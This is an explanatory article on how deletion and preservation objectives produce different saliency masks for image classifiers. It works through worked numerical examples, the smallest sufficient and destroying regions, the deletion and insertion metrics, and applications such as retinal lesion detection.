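# Deletion and preservation objectives in optimized saliency masks

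## Two questions a saliency mask can answer

A saliency mask marks the part of an input, usually an image, on which a classifier's output depends. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of two dogs "dog". The label stays if one dog is covered, because the other is still visible, but it changes if both are covered. A mask over one dog is therefore correct if the question is what is enough to keep the label, and a mask over both is correct if the question is what must be covered to change it. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) uses this example to distinguish the "smallest evidential region", the smallest area that must be left in place to keep the prediction, from the "smallest susceptive region", the smallest area whose alteration changes it. Both usually appear as a bright patch over a photograph, so readers need to know which kind of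 mask they are looking at.

People make such masks because accuracy alone does not show what a classifier relies on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier can identify every polar bear by detecting snow, and a mask that falls on the snow would reveal this. Mask methods belong to a larger family that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call removal-based explanations. These methods remove some features and record what happens to the output. The paper counts 26 of them. Many score each feature separately, whereas the methods described here search for a region as a whole.

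### Scores, masks and replacement content

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and returns one number for each class. The number for the class being studied is called the class score, and papers compute it differently. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use the probability, which comes from rescaling the network's raw outputs to be positive and sum to one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the raw output itself. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The probability of "dog" can fall because the raw output for another class rose, even if the raw output for "dog" stayed the same. Probabilities also change very little near one. A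 rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but increases the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

A mask gives every pixel or patch a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs to the selected region. Values in between mix the original pixel with replacement content. Replacement content is necessary because a network built for a full grid of pixels cannot take a picture with a hole in it. Fong and Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and a strong blur.

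None of these replacements is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a plain green patch may look like grass to the classifier and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Chang and colleagues therefore used a generative model to fill the hole with plausible pixels that match the surroundings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) fills it with a blend of two altered copies of the same picture, one heavily distorted and one heavily blurred. The paper describes its regions as sufficient "within the optimization composite". Every mask of this kind needs the same qualification, because its result has been shown only for the replacement content used to produce it.

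### The two objectives

Write $x$ for the image, $r$ for the replacement content, $m$ for the mask and $f_c$ for the class score. Two edited pictures matter, one that shows only the selected region and one that shows everything else:

$$x_{\text{only}} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r \qquad\qquad x_{\text{without}} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot r$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Fong and Vedaldi set out a "deletion game" and a "preservation game", which in this notation are

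$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f_c(x_{\text{without}})$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(x_{\text{only}})$$

Deletion is a search for a small region whose removal lowers the score, and preservation is a search for a small region that keeps the score high by itself. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, and weighting it by $\lambda$ penalizes larger regions. Without this penalty, selecting the whole picture would satisfy both objectives. Fong and Vedaldi also add a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages specks and fine patterns that could change the output by themselves.

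The mask values in these formulas don't always mean the same thing as in the originals. In Fong and Vedaldi's formulas for the two games, 1 marks a pixel that stays in the picture, so their deletion mask is 1 minus the one above. Their printed formula for blur reverses this convention.

Invented numbers for the two dogs show how the objectives behave. Suppose each dog fills a fifth of the picture, and the score for "dog" is 0.95 with both in view, 0.90 with only one and 0.05 with neither. Size is measured as a fraction of the picture, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

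| Selected region | Size cost | Score without it | Deletion loss | Score of it alone | Preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| One dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | **−0.80** |
| Both dogs | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.25** | 0.95 | −0.75 |

The mask covering both dogs has the lowest deletion loss, while the mask covering one dog has the lowest preservation loss. This depends on $\lambda$. Below 0.25, the extra 0.05 of score from the second dog outweighs the penalty on its area, so the mask covering both dogs also has the lowest preservation loss. Above 2.25, the area penalty is so large that the empty mask has the lowest deletion loss.

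Fong and colleagues object to this kind of trade-off because score, area and smoothness have no common unit, which makes it unclear what a given setting means. They instead fix the area, find the mask of that area with the greatest effect, repeat this for several areas, and take the smallest area at which the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is still a free choice, but it is easier to interpret. In the example with the dogs, a preservation threshold of 0.90 gives a mask covering one dog, and a threshold at the full 0.95 gives a mask covering both.

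Nobody can try every mask. Even a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells allows 2^784 on-or-off patterns. Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent, which goes as follows:

1. Start from some mask and build the edited picture.
2. Run the picture through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and compute the loss.
3. Work out, for every mask value at once, how a small change in it would alter the loss. This is the gradient.
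4. Move all the values a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keep them between 0 and 1, and repeat.

Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 rounds of this on a 28-by-28 mask, which they enlarged eightfold to cover the picture. The search is local, so the starting point can matter. In the table, hiding just one dog raises the deletion loss from 0.95 to 1.00, so a search that began with an empty mask and covered one dog first would have to increase the loss. They instead begin with a circle in the middle of the picture, just large enough to suppress the score by 99%. If that circle already hides both dogs, the search only has to trim it.

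The basic procedure is still in use. Trędowicz and colleagues optimize preservation masks by gradient descent over 2,000 rounds, on vision transformers and newer convolutional networks. Their method can also preserve an internal representation of the image instead of a class score. To produce masks faster, Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network that generates a mask in one pass, at more than a hundred images per second.

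### Names for the two regions

Dabkowski and Gal also supplied the names that later papers took up. The smallest sufficient region (SSR) is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region (SDR) is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. Preservation seeks the SSR and deletion the SDR. (Chang and colleagues keep the abbreviations but spell them out as "smallest supporting region" and "smallest deletion region".)

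Dabkowski and Gal use a photograph of seals as an example. The smallest sufficient region (SSR) is tiny and shows only parts of one seal's face, including whiskers. A person would struggle to recognize the animal from it, yet the classifier gave "seal" a probability of more than 90%. The smallest destroying region (SDR) is much larger because the evidence is redundant, and it has to remove the evidence for all the seals. Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single region that does well at both preserving and destroying the classification, so they wrote a combined loss to find one.

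A greedy version of the preservation search predates these methods. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, cut a picture into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose absence least lowered the score for the correct scene, until an early convolutional network got the scene wrong. When they used hand-outlined objects as the segments, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Because the least damaging segments go first, what remains approximates an SSR, so this is a preservation method even though it works by removal. Its weakness is that it judges segments one at a time, while gradient descent adjusts the whole mask together.

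### "Sufficient" and "necessary"

Many papers call the first idea sufficiency and the second necessity. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if the label changes when the set is masked. They also require that no smaller part of the set meets the same condition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same idea of sufficiency under the name "minimal sufficient pixel set".

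*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity by the model's average prediction. A set of features is sufficient if the average prediction stays within a tolerance of the original when the set is held fixed and the other features are drawn at random. It is necessary if removing it brings the average prediction within a tolerance of what the model returns when every feature is random.

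These definitions can give different results for the same pixels. Kelly and Chockler show a picture that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Their sufficient set keeps the label with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the highest score among so many classes. The set is sufficient if only the label must stay the same, but not if the score must stay within a tight tolerance of the original.

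The two dogs together are a destroying region, but neither dog is necessary, because the label stays as long as at least one of them is in view. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set, and prove that this is so exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction.

In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) describes a simple classifier that decides a patient has a disease. The patient is diabetic, overweight and of blood type A. Changing only the weight to underweight, or only the blood type to O, leaves the decision unchanged, but making both changes reverses it. Darwiche calls such a pair a "necessary reason", although neither feature is necessary on its own. Similarly, a deletion mask can include pixels that are not individually necessary for the classification.

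The logical definitions are also stricter than anything a mask establishes. Bassan and colleagues require a sufficient set to keep the prediction the same whatever values the other features take, whereas a mask optimizer tries only one or a few ways of filling those features in.

### The deletion and insertion metrics

"Deletion" is also the name of an evaluation metric, which is easy to confuse with the objective. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed it in *RISE*, along with a companion metric called insertion. Both take a finished saliency map from any method and rank the pixels from most to least salient. The deletion metric removes pixels in that order, a batch at a time, and records the class score after each batch. The insertion metric starts from a blank or blurred image and records the score as pixels are restored in the same order. Each metric is the area under the curve of class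 score against the fraction of pixels removed or restored. A good map gives a low deletion area because the score falls early, and a high insertion area because the score recovers early.

Suppose a map ranks one dog first, the other dog second and the background last. With the same invented scores as before, and batches of a fifth of the picture, the curves are:

| Fraction of pixels processed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
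|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as pixels are removed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score as pixels are restored | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.31 and an insertion area of 0.85. A map with the order reversed, background first, would get 0.85 for deletion and 0.31 for insertion.

A deletion or preservation objective is used to search for one region, with a penalty on the region's size. The deletion metric has no size penalty and scores a ranking of all the pixels, including the order of those that would not belong in any sensible mask. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) lists it beside an older, related metric, the "area over the perturbation curve" that Samek and colleagues published in 2016.

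Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement content for the two metrics. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form shapes, and the classifier may label an oval patch a balloon. On ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, their method averaged 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that builds its map from the network's activations and gradients.

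## Why redundant and jointly required evidence give different regions

The two objectives gave different masks for the two dogs because either dog was enough for the label. Deletion had to remove both dogs, while preservation had to keep only one. The opposite happens when a classifier needs two cues together, since removing either one lowers the score but preserving the score requires both. Invented scores for two equally large cues, A and B, show both patterns, with a size penalty of 0.1 per cue.

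### Two cues

Suppose first that the evidence is redundant. The class score is 0.02 with neither cue visible, 0.92 with only A, 0.90 with only B, and 0.97 with both.

| Selected region | Size cost | Score without it | Deletion loss | Score of it alone | Preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | **−0.82** |
| B | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
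| Both | 0.2 | 0.02 | **0.22** | 0.97 | −0.77 |

Deletion selects both cues and preservation selects only A. Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.07 and removing B alone lowers it by 0.05, both less than the penalty of 0.1 for each removal. Removing both lowers it by 0.95, which outweighs the two penalties. For preservation, adding B when A is already visible raises the score by only 0.05, again less than the penalty. Covert and colleagues warn of the same effect in methods that score features by removing them one at a time, where every member of a correlated group can get a score near zero even if the group matters a great deal.

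*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a group at Oregon State University, describes a photograph of a school bus in which a small patch is enough for a confident classification. The network also stays confident when that patch is missing.

Now suppose the classifier needs both cues. The score is 0.02 with neither, 0.05 with A alone, 0.08 with B alone and 0.97 with both.

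| Selected region | Size cost | Score without it | Deletion loss | Score of it alone | Preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.97 | **−0.77** |

Here preservation selects both cues and deletion selects only B. (It selects B rather than A because A scores slightly less by itself, so removing B leaves less behind.)

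Each objective selects the same region as it does at a penalty of 0.1 for any penalty between 0.05 and 0.475 per cue in the first table, and between 0.03 and 0.475 in the second. A loss that sums the two objectives selects both cues in both tables.

The two cases differ in how the presence of A changes B's contribution. In the redundant case, B raises the score by 0.88 when added to an empty picture and by 0.05 when A is already visible. In the jointly required case, B raises it by 0.06 on its own and by 0.92 when A is visible. A score is submodular if each piece's contribution can only shrink as other pieces are revealed, and supermodular if it can only grow. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that neither property holds in general when the explanation concerns a single input. One photograph can therefore contain redundant evidence in one place and jointly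 required evidence in another.

### Any k of n pieces

The same reasoning applies to a picture with n equal pieces of evidence, where the classifier recognizes the object whenever at least k of them are visible. The SSR then has k pieces. A mask that destroys the classification must leave at most k − 1 pieces, so the SDR has n − k + 1. The two sizes always add up to n + 1, so for a given n, the smaller one region is, the larger the other must be. The two regions also share at least one piece, because the picture contains only n.

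With ten pieces, the rule gives:

| Pieces needed (k) | SSR | SDR | Different SSRs of that size | Different SDRs of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 pieces | 9 pieces | 45 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 pieces | 5 pieces | 210 | 252 |
| 9 | 9 pieces | 2 pieces | 10 | 45 |

The first row is the redundant case, and the seals in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph belong near it. The last row is the jointly required case. The middle row is distributed evidence, where no piece is decisive and both regions cover about half of the evidence. There are hundreds of equally good regions of each kind, so the particular pieces in either mask mean very little, and the two objectives may select different pieces even though their regions are similar in size.

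A real score climbs gradually instead of jumping at k, and the size of each region then depends on the threshold. Suppose the log-odds of the class are −5.5 with no evidence in view, and each of the ten pieces adds 1. The probability rises like this:

| Pieces in view | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

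With a threshold at half the full score, the SSR has six pieces and the SDR five, as in the middle row above. A stricter test might require preservation to keep 90% of the full score and deletion to push it below 10%. Preservation then needs eight pieces, and deletion has to remove seven, because the score falls below 10% only when three or fewer remain. Both regions grow by two pieces and now share at least five, although the classifier is unchanged. Region sizes for the same network can therefore differ considerably between papers that use different thresholds.

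### When the two objectives must agree

Suppose that every piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is in view. Write $N$ for the set of all pieces, $S$ for the selected ones, $f(S)$ for the score with only $S$ in view, and $w_i$ for the contribution of piece $i$. Then

$$f(S) = f(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

$$f(N \setminus S) = f(N) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i = f(N) + f(\emptyset) - f(S)$$

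The second line is the score that deletion minimizes. It equals a constant minus the score that preservation maximizes, so at equal area both objectives select the same region, the one with the largest contributions. With a size penalty, the two losses also differ only by a constant, so they select the same region at every penalty.

So if the two objectives have different best regions at equal area, the pieces interact. The objectives also agree at equal area when the score is an increasing function of such a sum, as a probability is of log-odds, because a larger sum still means a higher score.

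With a size penalty, rescaling does matter. Suppose A and B from the redundant table contributed independently to the log-odds. Their joint probability would then be 0.9998 instead of 0.97. Losses that use the probability would still select both cues for deletion and only A for preservation, because a probability has almost no room to rise above 0.92. Losses that use the log-odds would select the same region as each other. A difference in size can therefore come from the scale alone. (The actual table contains redundancy on either scale: B adds 6.1 to the log-odds of an empty picture and only 1.0 once A is in view.)

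Deletion and preservation masks can agree at equal area even when the cues interact. In both two-cue tables, a mask limited to one cue would select the same cue under either objective, A in the redundant case and B in the jointly required case. Without that limit, the two objectives' masks differ only in size.

Preservation and deletion can select different regions even in an image with only three objects. Consider a picture of two dogs and a lead, all equally large. The classifier's score is 0.05 when none of them is visible, and it rises by 0.60 if at least one dog is visible and by 0.30 if the lead is. If the mask can select only one object, preservation keeps a dog, which scores 0.65 against 0.35 for the lead. Deletion removes the lead, because that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.65, while removing one dog changes nothing. Someone who saw only this deletion mask might conclude that the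 classifier recognizes dogs by their leads. If the mask can select two objects, deletion removes both dogs.

In practice, a disagreement between the deletion and preservation masks at equal area is weaker evidence than the proof implies, because the proof is about the best regions. The masks could also differ because the search stopped early or because a mask exploited the edit itself.

### How sufficient regions determine destroying ones

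The k-of-n rule assumes equal pieces, but a more general relation does not. A region is sufficient if the score reaches a fixed threshold when only that region is kept, and destroying if removing it leaves the score below the same threshold. A region of either kind is minimal if it no longer meets its definition after losing any of its pieces. A minimal region need not be the smallest, since a picture can have minimal regions of several sizes.

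Assume also that the score never falls when evidence is added. The minimal destroying regions are then the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient regions. A hitting set is a set that contains at least one piece from every region in a collection. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a region T misses some sufficient region S entirely. Removing T leaves S in view, perhaps with other evidence, and other evidence cannot lower the score. The score holds, so T is not destroying. Every destroying region must therefore meet every sufficient region.
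2. Suppose T is not destroying. Then whatever remains after removing T is itself a sufficient region, and T misses it. A region that meets every sufficient region must therefore be destroying.

Every sufficient region contains a minimal one, so a destroying region need only overlap the minimal ones. Likewise, a region is sufficient exactly when it overlaps every destroying region. If S misses a destroying region T, then S lies within what remains after removing T. That remainder scores too low, so S does too. If S is not sufficient, everything outside S is a destroying region that S misses.

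*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier's evidence as a logical "or" of several "ands". Suppose the label holds if A and B are both in view, or if C is. The minimal sufficient regions are then {A, B} and {C}, and the minimal destroying regions are {A, C} and {B, C}. The destroying regions correspond to the brackets when the same formula is written as an "and" of "ors", (A or C) and (B or C).

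Deletion only has to break every sufficient region, so it can leave some of the redundant evidence in place. Suppose the classifier recognizes each of two dogs from its muzzle and ears together. An SSR is then the muzzle and ears of one dog, while an SDR also has two pieces but takes one from each dog, for example both muzzles. The SDR needs at least one piece from every sufficient region, so if five of those regions have no piece in common, it needs at least five pieces.

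*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves the hitting-set relation for logical definitions of the two regions. It calls a minimal set of features "abductive" if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and "contrastive" if changing its values can change the prediction. The proof rests on Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, a general account of how to find the faulty parts of a system. The proof does not require a classifier whose score only rises with evidence. Adding a feature to a sufficient set always keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer cases for the guarantee to cover.

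The paper's running example is a decision tree with four features that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for anything long, and also for a short text that continues an earlier thread and has an unknown author. For a short text by a known author on a new thread, it predicts "reads". The two minimal changes that reverse this prediction are changing the length and changing both the thread and the author. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}. The paper lists the first as the only abductive explanation, but the second is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "reads" for every short text by a known author. Sufficient sets are easy to miss by inspection, even in a tree this small.

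Bassan, Amir and Katz's result follows directly. If a feature can change the prediction alone, every sufficient set must contain it, because a set that left it free to vary would not guarantee the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier to tell genuine handwritten digits from generated ones. For a genuine 6, they found many single pixels that could each change the answer, so every sufficient set contains all of them. They attribute the importance of pixels near the edge to a flaw in the generated digits, which often have a few grey pixels there.

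Across six tabular datasets about people, loans and email, they also found that sufficient sets tended to be larger than contrastive ones. This would be consistent with jointly required evidence, but the definitions also favor larger sufficient sets. A sufficient set has to withstand every possible value of the other features, while a contrastive set needs only one value that works. Masks with a single kind of replacement content do not have this built-in difference.

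### When adding evidence lowers the score

Masks lack the guarantee that the logical version relies on, so restoring more of the original image can lower the score. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "newt". The classifier still labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

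The first step of the proof fails here. If we keep only the sufficient pixels and the few that turn the label to "newt", the image is no longer classified as a ladybug. The removed pixels therefore form a destroying region, and it contains none of the sufficient pixels. The second step, that a region meeting every sufficient region is destroying, still holds because it did not use the assumption. But a destroying region no longer has to meet every sufficient region, so an SSR and an SDR can lie in entirely different parts of the picture.

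A stricter definition of sufficiency restores the overlap between sufficient and necessary sets. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for any classifier, a set of pixels overlaps every necessary set if it keeps the label no matter how much of the rest of the image is visible. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient whatever features are added to it, and proves a similar result for average predictions with a tolerance. If a super sufficient set and a necessary set shared no features, removing the necessary set would leave the super sufficient set intact. The prediction would then have to be close both to the original and to the prediction with every feature random, which is impossible if the tolerance is less than half the distance between those two predictions. Ordinary preservation masks may not meet this condition,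 because the optimizer never checks what happens when more of the image returns.

The same failure affects searches that remove one piece at a time, such as the greedy search by Zhou and colleagues. Suppose A alone scores 0.95, A with B scores 0.40, A with C scores 0.40, and all three together score 0.95, while B and C score little without A. Removing any one piece from the full picture lowers the score sharply, so the search stops and returns all three, although A alone would be enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that such a search always reaches a minimal set if the score never falls when features are added, and that it can fail to do so for explanations of a single input.

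They also prove that finding even a minimal set for one input to a neural network is NP-hard when the remaining features take their values from a fixed dataset. This means that no efficient general algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest either. SSR and SDR therefore aim for the smallest region, but a published mask is one region that a particular search found.

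### Where the search stops

Redundancy makes the target harder to reach for deletion. As with the two dogs, selecting one cue first raises the loss: in the first table, from 0.97 to 1.00 for A or 1.02 for B. But gradient descent changes both mask values at once, so whether it stalls also depends on the scores of partly hidden cues. The simplest assumption is to interpolate between the four known scores. If $u$ and $v$ are the fractions of A and B still in view, this gives

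$$f(u,v) = 0.02 + 0.90u + 0.88v - 0.83uv$$

With everything in view, hiding a little of A lowers the score at a rate of 0.90 − 0.83 = 0.07, and hiding a little of B lowers it at a rate of 0.05. The size penalty rises at a rate of 0.10 for either cue, so every small step raises the loss and a search that starts with an empty mask stays there. If the search starts with a faint mask instead, with values of 0.1 over both cues, the score falls at rates of 0.15 and 0.13. These exceed the penalty rate, so descent continues until both cues are fully hidden. A real network's score could be harder to lower, since it may stay high until a cue is heavily blurred.

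Preservation has the same problem when the evidence is jointly required. In the second table, its loss rises from −0.02 to 0.02 or 0.05 when the first cue is added to the mask, and falls to −0.77 only when the second is added. With the same interpolation, a search that starts from a full mask and shrinks it reaches the best region in all four cases. Fong and Vedaldi's starting circle for deletion works on a similar principle.

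Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) report in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that deletion searches sometimes settle on a poor mask. The fully replaced picture has a very low score, so they use it to guide the search. They average the slopes at about 20 points between the current picture and the fully replaced one, instead of using the slope at the current picture alone. In the redundant example, this average is 0.17 for A and 0.16 for B. Both exceed the penalty, so the search leaves the empty mask. Their method usually needs 10 to 20 steps instead of hundreds, although they note that it also sometimes stops at a local optimum.

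A coarse grid allows a broader search. Shitole and colleagues divided each picture into 49 patches and used beam search, which builds up several candidate regions in parallel and keeps the best at each step. The search found a region of ten patches or fewer that kept 90% of the original confidence in about 80% of pictures. Masks from Qi and colleagues' method did so in only about half. Part of that gap may come from the objective, since Qi and colleagues' method optimizes deletion and this test measures preservation.

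Even a perfect search may select a region whose loss is only slightly lower than another's. In the redundant table, preservation selects A with a loss of −0.82, while B has a loss of −0.80. A slightly different blur could reverse the order and move the mask to another part of the picture. Covert and colleagues observe more generally that methods of this kind tend to select one member of a correlated group, which can mislead users about the others. Deletion has the same problem with jointly required evidence, where it selects B with a loss of 0.15 over A with a loss of 0.18.

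In the k-of-n case, the number of alternatives grows roughly as $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ when k is near half of n. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sufficient sets can be of the same order for explanations that average over all inputs.

Shitole and colleagues show a goldfinch image that a network recognizes confidently from any of three largely separate regions, none of which stands out in two standard saliency maps. They propose showing several sufficient regions together, along with the drop in confidence when a patch is removed from each. To test this display, they showed people two partly hidden versions of a picture and asked which the network would score higher. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, participants were right 57% of the time without the display and 86% with it. Ordinary heatmaps gave no significant improvement over no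 explanation. Participants who saw several regions took about 70% longer to answer.

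## The case for removing evidence until the score drops

Deletion starts from the photograph that the classifier labelled and changes one part of it. If the score collapses, the prediction depended on that part. This is the "but-for" test of causation, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Kelly and Chockler use the same test to define necessary sets of pixels. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) apply a graded version, counting a visual cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the raw class score by at least a set amount, whether or not the label changes.

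Deletion also tends to leave more of the photograph in place. In the example of the two dogs, which each fill a fifth of the picture, deletion replaces 40% of the pixels and preservation replaces 80%. Replacing fewer pixels keeps the result closer to the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (Major, Lenis and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for medical scans, where filling in large areas can create anatomically implausible tissue. The advantage shrinks as the picture contains more redundant evidence, as in the photograph of the seals.

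Deletion may also work better on pictures that are hard to classify. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi compared masks from the two objectives by eye and preferred those from deletion. They argue that a picture always contains some evidence for the class that deletion can remove, whereas preservation may be unable to raise a low score without introducing artefacts. The network correctly classified only four of the 50 photographs of sunglasses they show, but the deletion masks fell on the glasses in most of the 50.

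### Checking a mask by making the edit

Anyone with access to the classifier can check a deletion mask by hiding the region and reading the new score. Fong and Vedaldi did this with GoogLeNet, a mid-2010s network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a picture of a truck, their mask covered the upper half of the vehicle, while another saliency method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box based on their mask sharply lowered the score for "truck", whereas blurring the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

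They repeated the comparison over many images. For each saliency map, they:

1. kept only the pixels above some cut-off,
2. drew the tightest box around them,
3. blurred the box and measured how far the score fell towards that of a fully blurred picture,
4. varied the cut-off and recorded the smallest box that achieved a given fall.

The optimized masks gave the smallest boxes, on average, whose removal lowered the score by 80, 90, 95 and 99%. The other methods did not search for small regions with this effect, so the result mainly shows that the optimization works.

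Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether a mask works only with the replacement content used to find it. They optimized masks with blur alone, smoothed them, turned them into on-or-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. Scores fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour.

The best-known example is a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", which shows a jar of sauce and a spoon. The mask selected the spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. They also call the spoon a "minimally sufficient" part, but the experiment does not establish that, because it tested the spoon only by removing it.

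Because the masks give a value at every point, Fong and Vedaldi could also use them to test whether animals' faces generally matter more to the network than their feet. They compared the mask values at eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes. The eyes mattered more on average in every class, though the difference was large for tigers and very small for bison.

They then made masks for adversarial images, which carry a faint pattern designed to make the classifier choose a wrong label. Deleting the evidence for the wrong label restored the classifier's original label in 41% of 5,000 cases.

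### Why the search starts from a disc

Fong and Vedaldi tried several starting masks, including random values, an empty mask and a full one. A mask that roughly covers the object and already suppresses the score worked best, so they start from a central disc. They enlarge its radius five pixels at a time until the score has fallen at least 99% of the way to that of the fully blurred picture. If no disc is large enough, they start with the whole picture replaced. They also soften the disc's edge, because a sharp outline could itself affect the classifier.

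The disc helps avoid the stalling that redundant evidence can cause, but the result still depends on where the search starts. If deleting any one of several regions could sharply lower the score, the search is more likely to end with one that the disc already covered.

### Masks for single pixels

Fong and Vedaldi's masks are smooth patches, too coarse to show a wire fence or a burst capillary. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduced FGVis, which gives every pixel its own mask value in each colour channel. FGVis replaces what it removes with grey. It needs no smoothness penalty, because a filter on the gradients keeps the mask from creating features that aren't in the original picture.

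Wagner and colleagues tried both objectives and preferred deletion. It gave the finest and "most visually pleasing" masks, selected fewer pixels and usually needed the fewest steps. A mask's visual appeal is weak evidence that it is correct. Deletion was usually faster because a search that starts from the complete picture has to change only a few values. Deletion searches that started from a completely grey picture gave similar masks, so the starting point seems to have mattered less here than it did for Fong and Vedaldi.

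Deletion can reveal associations that a network learned from its training set. In Wagner and colleagues' hockey pictures, the search had to remove pixels from the players and their sticks as well as the puck to make GoogLeNet drop the label "hockey puck". The same happened with ping-pong balls, players and bats. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to associate the ball or puck with the people who usually appear beside it. If the puck alone were enough to keep the label, a preservation mask could have shown only the puck and hidden the players' contribution. The paper presents these pictures as examples, without a count of how often the pattern occurs.

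The same paper used preservation masks to study a bias towards colour. On VGG16, another standard network of the period, the masks for school buses kept mostly yellow, while those for minivans kept edges in no consistent colour. Wagner and colleagues then checked this by swapping the colour channels of the whole picture. Of 21 minivans that the network had classified correctly, 83% kept their label after the swap, compared with 8% of 42 school buses.

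### Lesions in medical images

Deletion suits medical scans because the evidence in them can be redundant. If any one of several lesions is enough for a diagnosis, a mask that removes the diagnosis has to affect all of them. Wagner and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of a set of 88,702 retinal photographs. The labels indicated only whether the patient had diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, and did not mark any lesions. The search then deleted pixels until the classifier's probability of disease fell below 10% or it reached 500 steps.

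They compared the masks with lesions that four experts had outlined on 89 other retinal images, counting a pixel as part of a lesion if at least three experts agreed. For each type of lesion, the table gives the percentage of images containing it in which the method detected it. The last column is for an earlier method that also learned from image labels alone but used coarser heatmaps.

| Lesion type | FGVis, 25% overlap required | FGVis, 50% overlap required | Earlier heatmap method, 50% overlap required |
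|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhages | 100 | 90.5 | 97.2 |
| Hard exudates | 94.7 | 81.6 | 93.3 |
| Soft exudates | 90.0 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
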